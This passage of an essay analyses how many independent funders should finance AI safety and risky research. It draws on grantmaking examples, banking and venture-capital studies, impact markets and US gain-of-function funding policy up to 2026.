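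Staff who move between foundations bring their opinions with them, and people who joined a field for the same reasons start out with similar beliefs. Donors whose money comes from one AI company have even more in common, because the company tends to hire people who already think that careful developers should build powerful AI, and the donors' wealth rises with its share price. They could all overrate the same research and underrate groups that want to slow the company down. Government institutes and older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan also pay for work on AI, and they are less likely to have these particular biases.

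The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real figure for AI funders. Counting how often they agree would not provide it. In the last quarter of 2020, EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund approved three grants that a separate funder of work on human survival had also approved. The two funders may have made the same mistakes, or the three projects may have been good. Telling which would require knowing how valuable the projects really were.

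### One organisation, many deciders

The number of organisations can be a poor guide to how many people can approve a grant. A foundation with forty grant officers makes one decision about a project if a committee must agree on every grant, but it may make forty if each officer has a separate budget.

Some funders do this deliberately by appointing *regrantors*, people who grant part of the funder's money on their own judgment. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation's Future Fund announced that it had invited 21 regrantors, typically with between $250,000 and a few million dollars each to spend in about six months. It wanted to find good projects that large funders miss. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, and by mid-June they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these were in AI. The fund ended when FTX collapsed that November.

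The fund told regrantors that the role was "extremely independent", but it still screened their recommendations, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity rules. A harmful project therefore needed approval from both a regrantor and the fund, which usually decided within 72 hours.

A stricter screen gives more protection. Suppose fifteen regrantors with independent errors consider a project worth −1. Without a screen, the project has a 92.5% chance of getting money. If the fund also makes its own independent estimate and blocks everything it rates below zero, the chance falls to 14.7%. If the fund looks only for serious dangers and blocks what it rates below −1, the chance is 46%. Even with hundreds of regrantors, the strict screen would keep the chance at or below 15.9%, the same as for a single funder. But the fund recruited some regrantors through its existing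 networks, so the screeners may have shared some of the regrantors' errors, which would weaken the screen.

The fund also did not publish its list of regrantors, which made it harder for an applicant to ask one after another until somebody agreed. But it paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grants, which rewarded them for approving projects.

Manifund, a charity that runs a website for funding projects and also has regrantors, relies more on openness. It posts proposals publicly for anyone to comment on, and its staff make a light final check. It rarely consults other funders. In 2023 one of its team estimated that Manifund had asked the Long-Term Future Fund or another grantmaker, Lightspeed Grants, about two of its roughly twenty grants. He hadn't asked about more mostly because he didn't want to bother them. A funder that accepts applications in rounds can send other funders forty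 names at once, but one that makes grants continuously has to interrupt them each time.

An ordinary grantmaking committee can also come close to a one-approval rule. EA Funds deliberately chose managers with somewhat different views who trust different experts, and if any one manager is very excited about an application, the fund generally funds it. This protects applicants from being rejected because one person dislikes them. It also gives an application to the Long-Term Future Fund several chances to find an enthusiastic manager, even though an outsider would count the fund as one funder.

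### What the Long-Term Future Fund turned down

A project that several funders have refused can still look new to the next one. This leads to *adverse selection*, in which the pool of applicants gets worse because other funders have already taken the better ones. In 2023 a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund published anonymised examples of applications that a central grantmaker had rejected, most of them from his own experience at the fund.

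One application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements from people in the field. After reading it closely and discussing it, he and his colleagues could not tell how the proposed work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A donor in a hurry might easily have relied on the endorsements. Of the examples, this one most resembles a project that speeds up AI capabilities under another name.

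The fund discovered other problems only by asking around. One academic claimed to have a new line of safety research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field said it was common. Another funder had serious doubts about the professional competence of someone who wanted to work in a sensitive area. In another case, rumours led to an investigation that left the grantmaker unwilling to support the applicant. He had in mind evidence such as plagiarism, faked data and mistreatment of colleagues. Some applicants were merely poor value, such as a researcher who had already received a grant and produced neither results nor an explanation.

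According to the grantmaker, other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of these projects. Some donors told a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund that they had backed a project because they were confident the fund would do so, and they could pay sooner. The manager looked into these grants and found that the fund had already rejected some of the projects, which the donors would have learned by asking. He doubted that several others would have met the fund's standard.

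The grantmaker also described a case where his caution was unnecessary. He had started to investigate a few minor warning signs in an applicant's history when he learned that another funder had already paid, apparently without making the same checks. He later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. If every funder had waited for him, a sound project would have been delayed.

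These examples show that rejected projects sometimes find other backers, but not how often. The grantmaker chose them partly because they illustrated possible harms, and he changed some details and merged some cases to protect people's identities. Readers hear only the fund's side and aren't told which projects later got money or how those turned out. The grantmaker also says most rejections happen because a project's expected benefits don't justify its cost. Many of the donors who stepped in may therefore have wasted money without doing harm.

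A funder who hears that the Long-Term Future Fund refused a project will find it hard to know why. The fund may have found evidence of misconduct, preferred another project, or lacked anyone who understood the subject. It often cannot explain, because its reasons include private information or would take too long to write up fairly. If other funders treated every refusal as a warning, they would approve fewer harmful projects, but they would also reject good projects that the fund had refused by mistake.

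### What happens when a second bank can lend

Banks know how much they lose on bad loans, so lending provides better evidence about rejected applicants. In *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, Broecker (1990) modelled banks that each give applicants an imperfect test of their ability to repay. The tests are independent, so as the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one, which makes the average borrower less creditworthy.

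Suppose 1,000 people want loans, of whom 800 are good risks and 200 are bad. Each bank's test is right 80% of the time, and anyone a bank rejects tries the next one.

| Banks | Good risks who get a loan | Bad risks who get a loan | Bad risks as a share of borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 40 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 768 | 72 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 800 | 134 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 800 | 179 | 18.2% |

The second bank lends to 128 more good risks and 32 more bad ones, which could easily be worthwhile. Going from five banks to ten adds loans to more than 40 bad risks and almost no good ones, because nearly all the good ones already have a loan.

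Each round of refusals also leaves a riskier pool of applicants. The first bank turns away 320 people, half of whom are good risks. If a second bank turns away 160 of those, only one in five of the people it rejects is a good risk. A third bank that mistakes them for ordinary applicants will expect four in five to be good risks.

Broecker's banks also compete on interest rates. When they all charge the same rate, any bank can attract better borrowers by charging slightly less, because people apply there before other banks have rejected them. A foundation has no interest rate to cut, but it might get the same advantage by replying faster or asking for less paperwork.

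### Loan losses in cities with more banks

Shaffer (1997) was the first to test this theory on real loans, in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*. He used 1990 figures for nearly 3,000 established American banks in more than 300 metropolitan areas, and compared the share of loans that each bank wrote off because it did not expect repayment. This share averaged about 1%.

Banks in areas with more competitors had higher write-off rates. A sixth bank in an area was associated with a rise of 2.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and a tenth with a rise of 1.6. By the same formula, the rate would be about 16 basis points higher in an area with fifteen banks than in one with five, a difference of roughly a sixth of the average rate. Shaffer had expected the effect to weaken as banks were added, because rejected borrowers eventually give up and later banks learn little that earlier ones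 did not know.

The effect is small compared with everything else that makes loans fail. The number of banks and three other factors together explain less than 2% of the differences in write-offs. Shaffer also acknowledges that competition may lead banks to relax their standards, which would raise losses even if no rejected applicant tried a second bank.

Shaffer found a much larger difference for new banks, which can attract applicants every existing bank has already rejected. In quarterly data from 1986 to 1995, new banks wrote off less than average in their first year, perhaps because loans take time to go bad. From the third year to the sixth, they wrote off roughly twice as much as mature banks, and their losses stayed clearly higher until the ninth. Inexperience could produce the same pattern, but he thinks it's unlikely to be the whole explanation, because regulators require a new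 bank to have experienced people in key posts.

The donors who start giving away AI fortunes in 2027 will be in a similar position to a new bank. Their first applicants will include teams that existing funders have been turning down for years, and a new foundation will have little record of its own to help identify those teams. Judging by the first-year figures, a new donor could also mistake a lack of early failures for good judgment, when the worst projects have not yet had time to fail.

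### When every bank uses the same test

The number of banks had no detectable effect on consumer loan losses. One likely reason is that American lenders check the same credit records and often use the same scoring formulas, so a person rejected by one bank will probably be rejected by the next. Other explanations are possible. Credit card companies, for example, compete nationally rather than city by city.

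Shaffer calculates that twenty banks sharing a test that is right only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, would have the same loss rate as twenty banks using independent tests that are each right 90% of the time. This is because a bad risk has twenty chances to get through when the banks test independently, but only one when they share a test.

But the single test would also reject 47% of good borrowers, and no other bank would lend to them. With twenty separate tests, practically every good borrower gets a loan. Shaffer notes that banks may prefer separate tests when most applicants are good and bad loans cost little. AI funders who rely on a shared opinion face the same tradeoff between stopping harmful projects and funding good ones. A shared opinion works best where harmful proposals are common or very damaging, as they might be for models trained on dangerous viruses.

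More bad loans did not seem to make the cities poorer. Household income grew faster during the 1980s in areas with more banks. In an area with five banks, one more was associated with about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points of extra growth over ten years. Shaffer could not establish whether the banks caused this. If they did, one reason may be that a risky business can benefit its city even if lending to it is a bad bet for the bank, which loses money if the business fails but gets no share of the profits if it does very well.

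This finding should not reassure anyone about harmful projects, because they leave society worse off even if they repay their funders. Lending data can suggest how easily rejected applicants find money elsewhere, but not how much damage they do with it.

### Coal companies and gun dealers

Large groups of banks have sometimes refused to lend to entire industries, which gives a more direct test of whether borrowers can find other lenders. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studies banks that promised to restrict lending to coal companies, as 82 did between 2014 and 2021. The banks that withdrew had been providing 60% of the industry's debt finance.

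The two economists compared companies by how much they had depended on those banks before the policies existed, which helps separate the effect of the refusals from a general decline in coal. Companies whose dependence was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20% less each year. Green and Vallee saw no sign that these companies found new lenders or sold shares to raise the missing money, though banks they already worked with may have lent somewhat more. After 2015, power plants whose owners were that much more dependent were also 41% more likely to close in any given year.

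Operation Choke Point had nearly the opposite result. From 2013, the US Department of Justice pressured some banks to drop legal but controversial businesses, including gun dealers, tobacco sellers and gambling sites. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,670 affected firms using confidential Federal Reserve records. The targeted banks cut credit to small and medium-sized firms by about 10%, but most firms fully replaced it at other banks on similar terms. On average, their profits and investment did not change. Only smaller firms that were already heavily in debt ended up with somewhat less credit.

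Billy Xu, one of the study's economists, blames the failure on the Justice Department's decision to target only some banks. In University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed*, he compares this to turning off one tap and leaving the others running. Lenders withdrew more widely from coal companies, which also needed larger loans that are harder to replace. A new lender has to learn a great deal about a mine or power station before financing it for decades. Green and Vallee expect refusals to work best when a business depends on outside money and new lenders cannot easily replace its usual ones.

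A refusal also has no effect if the lender doesn't keep to it. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined earlier bank policies against companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. They found no meaningful change, on average, in lending or mining. Banks seem to have announced the policies under pressure and to improve their image, although larger banks and those facing media attention were more likely to cut these loans.

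Coefficient Giving's share of donations to AI safety nonprofits is at least as large as the withdrawing banks' share of coal lending, so a nonprofit with a very large budget that Coefficient turns down is in a similar position to a coal company whose banks have withdrawn. The virology engineers are more like the gun dealers, because a donor can give them the $2 million they need without a long relationship or much technical knowledge. If nine of the fifteen foundations publicly pledged not to fund such models, and the foundations' errors were independent, there would still be about a 65% chance that at least one of the other six would approve a project worth −1.

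The engineers would have to keep applying, though. Loan applicants give up when another application isn't worth the trouble, and grant applicants presumably do too. A team that stops after three refusals applies to at most three funders, however many exist, and its chance of getting a project worth −1 approved is 40%. Filling in a different form for each foundation wastes much of good researchers' time, but it also makes some teams with bad projects give up. A standard application sent to every funder at once would remove both effects, unless it also listed the funders that had already refused.

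## The good projects that extra funders rescue

Funders also reject good projects, and a team that keeps applying is sometimes right about its own work. A *missed project* is a good one that nobody finances. Each new funder gives rejected good projects another chance, but it also gives harmful ones another chance of being approved by mistake. Whether a new funder does more good than harm depends on how well it tells the two apart, which projects are still looking for money when it arrives, and how much damage a harmful project does.

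### When any funder may approve and when all must

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead as soon as any one decision-maker approves it, which is mostly how AI grantmaking works. In a *hierarchy*, each level passes on only the projects it approves, so a project needs approval from every level.

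Suppose two independent funders each approve 70% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones. If a project needs approval from only one of them, 91% of good projects and 19% of harmful ones get funded. If it needs approval from both, 49% of good projects and 1% of harmful ones do. Requiring only one approval therefore funds nearly twice as many good projects and nineteen times as many harmful ones.

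Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show that a polyarchy compares better with the alternatives when more of the proposals are good, or when the gain from a good project is larger relative to the loss from a bad one. If almost every proposal is good, any screening is a mistake.

### How many funders do more good than harm

Suppose 1,000 projects seek funding, 900 good and 100 harmful, and funders have the same approval rates as before. One funder finances 630 good projects and 10 harmful ones. A second funder sees the 270 good and 90 harmful projects that the first refused, and finances 189 and 9 of them. When a fifth funder looks, about 7 good projects and 66 harmful ones remain. It finances 5 good projects and nearly 7 harmful ones.

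The table counts each good project as one unit of benefit. The last three columns show the total benefit minus the total damage, each for a different amount of damage per harmful project.

| Funders | Good projects financed | Harmful projects financed | Net benefit if damage is 1 unit | If damage is 10 units | If damage is 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 10 | 620 | 530 | −370 |
| 2 | 819 | 19 | 800 | 629 | −1,081 |
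| 3 | 876 | 27 | 849 | 605 | −1,834 |
| 4 | 893 | 34 | 858 | 549 | −2,546 |
| 5 | 898 | 41 | 857 | 488 | −3,197 |
| 15 | 900 | 79 | 821 | 106 | −7,041 |

If a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, the first four funders help and the fifth does slightly more harm than good. If the damage is ten times as large, only the first two funders help. If it is a hundred times as large, even a single funder does net harm, because its 10 harmful projects outweigh its 630 good ones.

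For each project seeking money, the nth funder adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3^(n − 1) good projects and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9^(n − 1) harmful ones. Dividing one by the other shows how many good projects it finances for each harmful one:

63 / 3^(n − 1).

The first funder adds 63 good projects for each harmful one it adds, and the next four add 21, 7, 2.3 and 0.8. The ratio falls by two thirds each time because each funder leaves 30% of the remaining good projects unfunded, compared with 90% of the harmful ones. Another funder is worth having as long as its ratio is greater than the number of good projects needed to offset the damage from one harmful project.

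Sah and Stiglitz's general formula for the best size of a polyarchy gives the same best numbers of funders, about four, two and zero, if reading proposals costs nothing. Reading costs make the best number smaller. A harmful project takes more of the readers' time than a good one, since with four funders it gets 3.4 readings on average and a good one gets 1.4.

Having too many funders reduces the net benefit only slightly when a harmful project does no more harm than a good one does good. Fifteen funders then achieve only 4% less than the ideal four, whereas a single funder achieves 28% less. If a harmful project does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, fifteen funders achieve 83% less than two would, and twenty-two do slightly more harm than good overall. If it does a hundred times as much, two funders who must both agree would finance 441 good projects and one harmful one, for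 a net benefit equal to 341 good projects. The same two funders acting separately would do net harm equal to the benefit of more than a thousand good projects.

The calculation assumes that funders judge independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the fifth funder approves fewer of the projects that the others refused, both good and harmful.

The answers also depend heavily on the percentages, which are only illustrative. If half the proposals were harmful, two funders would help at equal damage and none at ten times. If 90% were good but funders approved only 1% of harmful ones, six would help at equal damage, four at ten times and two at a hundred times. A field can therefore benefit from having more funders if they are good at spotting danger.

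### Venture firms that let one partner decide

Some investors choose a one-approval rule. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers* that major venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, let a single partner commit the firm to an early investment. The firms say they do this to "catch outliers".

A 2020 draft of the paper, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, describes a survey of 35 of the largest American firms. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let one partner invest whatever the others think. Another 30% allow this unless a colleague vetoes the deal. Only 20% use a single-partner rule at the next stage, and fewer do for mature start-ups, where most want a majority or a consensus.

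The difference probably reflects where investors' returns come from. At least three quarters of the seed rounds in the draft's data returned nothing to investors, but the top 1% returned 125 times the stake or more, compared with 20 times or more for the top 1% of later rounds. A firm that misses one of the rare seed successes may lose more than it would by backing dozens of failures. Amplify Partners, a venture firm with no investment committee, explains its practice by saying that "false negatives will kill you faster than false positives ever will."

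Malenko and colleagues' model shows why a majority would miss these companies. A start-up's value is the sum of many qualities, such as its technology, its team and the demand for its product, and each partner can judge only one of them. Suppose the qualities have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. An enormously valuable start-up is then likely to be extraordinary in one respect and mediocre in the rest. Only one partner sees anything special, so a majority vote would reject the company. If the qualities follow a bell curve, the best companies tend to be good all round, and a majority is better at finding them.

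In the draft's numerical example, a firm with five partners makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times the stake is 56% if any one partner can approve an investment, 20% if three must agree and 15% if all five must. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that the example exaggerates the gap because it assumes that what one partner learns is unrelated to what the others learn.

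The single-partner rule also depends on partners sharing the same goal. If they care more about their pet projects than about the firm's returns, they champion too many weak companies, and a stricter rule works better. The same problem could arise with grant officers, who can also have pet projects.

Partners may also become more careful when they know that one yes vote is enough to fund a company. The venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson switched to a one-vote rule after its committee had turned down companies that later succeeded. Piezunka and Schilke recount in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* that the partners then became much less willing to vote yes, so the change didn't have the effect the firm wanted. The two researchers found the same tendency in an experiment where people played venture partners voting on start-ups.

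This is some evidence that people correct for being the optimist whose vote decides the outcome, even when no one tells them to. But the partners knew the rule and who else was voting, and a new donor may not know these things.

### When the investor's loss has a limit and society's does not

Manifund makes a similar argument about charitable funding, saying that letting its regrantors approve grants alone encourages more speculative grants. Its ten regrantors in 2025 included Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a start-up whose aim of automating all work had angered some people in AI safety, so Manifund was not recruiting only people with conventional views.

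Manifund's best example is Timaeus, an AI safety group that four regrantors gave its initial funding of $143,000 in August 2023. One regrantor decided to fund it, and his endorsement persuaded at least two of the others to contribute. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund describes this as the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Another success, Neuronpedia, began as a $2,500 proposal. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models.

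Manifund argues that a few successes like these can prove the value of the whole programme. The later grant to Timaeus is good evidence that the regrantors spotted something early, although it reflects another funder's confidence rather than benefit to the world. A few successes are enough only if the failed projects do no harm beyond wasting their grants.

A programme might make 100 grants of $100,000, of which one does $50 million of good, 98 achieve nothing, and one does $100 million of harm to the public. After subtracting the $10 million spent, the world is $60 million worse off. An investor who spent the same amount and also had one $50 million success, but whose other 99 stakes were merely worthless, would have made $40 million.

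Malenko and colleagues' model assumes that the investor's losses are limited, because each quality of a project can be extremely good but only moderately bad. If a project could be extremely bad in one respect, perhaps only one reviewer would recognise the danger, and the same reasoning would favour letting one pessimist block it. With the virology model, that reviewer might be the only one who knows how to use its predictions to make a virus. When a project could be either wonderful or disastrous, both arguments have some force, so the case for letting one optimist fund it is much weaker than it is for a software start-up.

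### Markets that pay only for success

Some people have proposed *impact markets*, which would fund charity through investors who can lose only what they put in. Investors buy shares in a charitable project before it starts, and philanthropists buy the shares from them later if it succeeds. The philanthropists no longer have to predict what will work, and investors profit by predicting well.

Shares in a project that ends in disaster are worth nothing, the same as shares in one that had no effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* gives the example of a $1 million plan to rid Senegal of malaria, with a 75% chance of doing $5 million of good and a 25% chance of causing cancers that do $100 million of harm. On average, the plan would do about $20 million more harm than good. An investor who cares only about money would still back it, because philanthropists would pay $5 million for the shares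 if it worked, so a $1 million stake would bring in $3.75 million on average.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, point out that an impact market could finance a project even if everybody agreed it was harmful on average. A harmful project needs a funder who overrates it under ordinary grantmaking, but in an impact market it may need only some chance of turning out well. Their examples of projects that could do serious accidental harm include dangerous machine learning or virology experiments and work that intensifies competition between AI laboratories.

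More buyers make this worse, since the price of the shares depends on whichever future philanthropist will pay most. Careful buyers do little to lower the price by refusing, and betting against the project doesn't help much either. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending well and selling for $1 million, its shares are worth $100,000 on average, and anyone who bets on a lower value should expect to lose.

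One remedy is for philanthropists to pay no more than a project seemed worth before it began, counting its risks. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt this is enough. People who know that a gamble succeeded tend to underestimate how risky it was, and a less careful philanthropist can simply buy whatever turned out well. Commenters on their essay suggested making teams put down a deposit, which they would lose if the project did harm, or buy insurance against the damage. Either would discourage some bad gambles, but no deposit or ordinary insurer could cover the cost of a pandemic.

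Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were building an impact market, replied that they had spent about nine months thinking almost entirely about the dangers. They expected the market to draw on many more people than existing grantmakers could, and expected these people's different backgrounds and contacts to help them find projects the large funders never hear about. They compared giving up on the idea to abandoning self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also saw great potential in such markets if someone could solve the problem of harmful projects. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether to launch before that problem was solved. This question matters more for AI and virology than for malaria nets, where a failed project usually just wastes money.

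### Mavericks who were right

A longer historical record also seems to favour letting one person act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes them as writing that much of what people now recognise as progress came from "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries" whom their contemporaries opposed. They also allow that the curse may have done humanity more good than harm.

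They acknowledged in the 2013 version of their paper that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Similarly, someone with an unpopular idea has a better chance of getting funded when there are forty possible backers than when there is one, and the most original projects may depend most on finding an unusual funder.

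Many of the essay's heroes, however, opposed people who did not share their aims. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery. Their opponents had not honestly misjudged the common good, so these cases are weak evidence of whether the most optimistic of fifteen well-meaning foundations is likely to be right. One commenter made this point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers, and thought the curse applied more strongly to effective altruists because they have similar values.

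Stanislav Petrov, another of the essay's examples, did good by refusing to set something off, which is closer to a veto. He was the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles, and he judged the alarm false and did not report an attack.

Readers of the essay also disagreed about whether the past is a good guide. One thought that acting alone had been beneficial so far but might not stay that way, because new inventions could end human history. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same, and listed bronze, gunpowder and new trade routes among the innovations that people once feared. The past record cannot settle this, because nobody would survive to record an invention that killed everyone. It is better evidence about mistakes that people survive and can correct. For example, if Ignaz Semmelweis had been wrong that doctors should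 wash their hands, hospitals could have dropped the practice.

A third reader suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises putting extra weight on a conclusion when forecasters who usually differ agree on it. Pressure to conform would destroy the evidence that such agreement provides. Funders who followed the reader's suggestion would form separate opinions of the virology model and compare them before anyone pays, which preserves much of the value of having several funders. But a brilliant project would still go unfunded if fourteen funders disliked it after hearing the fifteenth's reasons.

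### Relying on one large funder

Having very few funders can be harmful even when they choose well. Lewars thinks the best test for overly concentrated funding is whether anyone else could become an organisation's main supporter if the current one left. Many organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving have no such replacement. He has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Presumably some ideas never become proposals for this reason, so they would not appear in any count of rejected projects.

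A single grant officer's opinion can also decide whether an organisation survives. Even an excellent officer has blind spots and limited time, and Lewars expects people in separate organisations to catch each other's mistakes more often than colleagues in one office would. He also doubts that one organisation can assess both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones well. The two sizes need different amounts of checking and different deadlines, since small groups can run out of money while they wait for a decision.

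The new AI fortunes would make such delays worse if they all went through existing grantmakers. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, together granted about $1.4 billion last year. Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, which would limit the pair to about $2.8 billion. Ransohoff estimates the new money at $37 billion a year. The money these two grantmakers could not handle would sit unused while good projects went unfunded.

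The FTX collapse in November 2022 showed what can happen when a dominant funder disappears. Murphy (2022), in *Proposal*, calculated from a funding database that the FTX Foundation's Future Fund accounted for $157 million, or 70%, of an estimated $223 million for reducing catastrophic risks and improving the long-term future that year. Lewars calls the foundation a relatively small part of the effective altruism world at the time, which can also be true, because that world included much larger spending on global health. People working on threats such as AI were the most affected. They lost their main funder and were exposed to the legal and reputational consequences of a fraud they had nothing to do with.

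In the worked example, losing one of four funders ends 17 of 893 good projects, while losing the only funder ends all 630. But this assumes the remaining funders can afford to take over the projects they like, which they probably can't if the funder that failed had 70% of the money.

Murphy suggested that no funder should provide more than about 10% of a field's money, although he said he had made up the number to illustrate the idea. If Coefficient provides $1.2 billion of the $1.6 billion going to AI safety this year, other donors would have to give $10.8 billion a year, twenty-seven times what they give now, to bring its share down to 10%. An additional $1.6 billion from other donors would halve its share to 37.5% and give many organisations a realistic second option for funding.

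Ofer, who co-wrote the warning about impact markets, objected that Murphy's proposal could make the unilateralist's curse worse unless the funders coordinated well. Lewars would address that danger by having a handful of large, professionally run funders rather than hundreds. He also thinks a lone funder is dangerous, because it has no equal to talk it out of a bad decision. The worked example partly supports him, since a second funder does more good than harm even when harmful projects are ten times as damaging as good ones are beneficial. But his handful includes only foundations that could rival Coefficient in size, and leaves out the many individual donors who could pay for a small project alone.

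## Government review of dangerous biology before funding

Biology funders have been rejecting projects as too dangerous for longer than AI funders have. Since 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has sent some proposals for a special safety review. Such a review can make one funder more careful, but it may not stop a project that other funders can pay for.

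*Dual-use research* is research meant to do good whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine could help scientists improve the vaccine, or help someone make a virus that resists it. *Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Most of it, such as modifying yeast to produce a drug, is uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous microbe spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Supporters hope these experiments will show which natural changes to watch for and help scientists prepare vaccines in advance. Critics fear that an accident or a deliberate release could start a pandemic.

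In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found broad agreement that this research carries risks, but no agreement on how far it has directly led to vaccines or treatments. Well-meaning funders could therefore reach very different estimates of the same experiment's value, which makes a mistaken approval more likely when any one of them can fund it alone.

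### Bird flu and the 2014 funding pause

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. A US advisory board asked two journals to leave out some details, then changed its mind, and both studies appeared in full in 2012.

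NIH had already paid for both studies when the argument started. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work until January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two documents the next month with new rules for research on certain pathogens. One introduced a health department review of some H5N1 proposals before they could receive funding.

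A further policy in September 2014 required universities to look for dual-use risks in work with 15 listed agents. The list left out the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, as the Associated Press noted in *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014). A month later the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the bird flu dispute and a series of unrelated accidents at government laboratories led to the pause. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

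### Four proposals in seven years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, introduced a permanent review. NIH's scientific reviewers first judged whether a proposal had merit. If it did, NIH decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is roughly a microbe that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful. NIH referred proposals that met this test to a department panel, which weighed the risks and benefits. The panel's advice was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and the agency funding the work made the final decision.

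The panel reviewed only four projects before the framework ended, according to the final count in *Research Reviews* by ASPR, the HHS office that prepares for health emergencies. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and then redirected to safer work during the pause. The panel accepted both in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks, and NIH released the money in 2019. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the panel found their pandemic-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the 2019 project without that work and did not fund the 2024 project.

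The panel was evidently willing to say no, but it reviewed only the proposals NIH sent it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the policy unclear and warned of gaps that could let risky research through. The auditors wanted HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" so that officials would refer proposals consistently.

The best-known dispute over a referral involved a 2014 grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, for bat coronavirus research partly carried out at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH concluded that the experiments fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. Critics thought both should have covered them. Either way, the system relied on the funder to recognise the danger in a project it already wanted to support. A funder that badly underrates a risk is the most likely both to approve the project and to skip asking for a second opinion.

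### The 2024 policy and the 2025 executive order

In May 2024 the White House announced a replacement that combined the rules for dual-use research with those for pandemic pathogens. Universities and funding agencies would oversee dual-use research, and the most dangerous work would also need a review by the funding agency's parent department. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn little about the research under review.

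The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for ending federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and for suspending federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the new policy was ready.

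The replacement was due on 2 September 2025, but the White House did not approve one until 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. In the meantime, NIH paused 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to a report in the journal Science, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. A project falls under the ban if it could have significant negative consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

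- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Some scientists think these organisms could threaten all life on Earth, while others consider a ban premature. The new rules apply to any microbe or biological toxin that can cause harm, whereas earlier rules relied heavily on lists of agents.

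A second category, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that might lead to one of the same outcomes. Agencies can fund it only after an independent review to make sure it isn't the banned kind. The policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern, or by people and institutions of concern elsewhere abroad. Before funding research in other countries, agencies must check that safety oversight is good enough.

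### Who must flag a project and who reviews it

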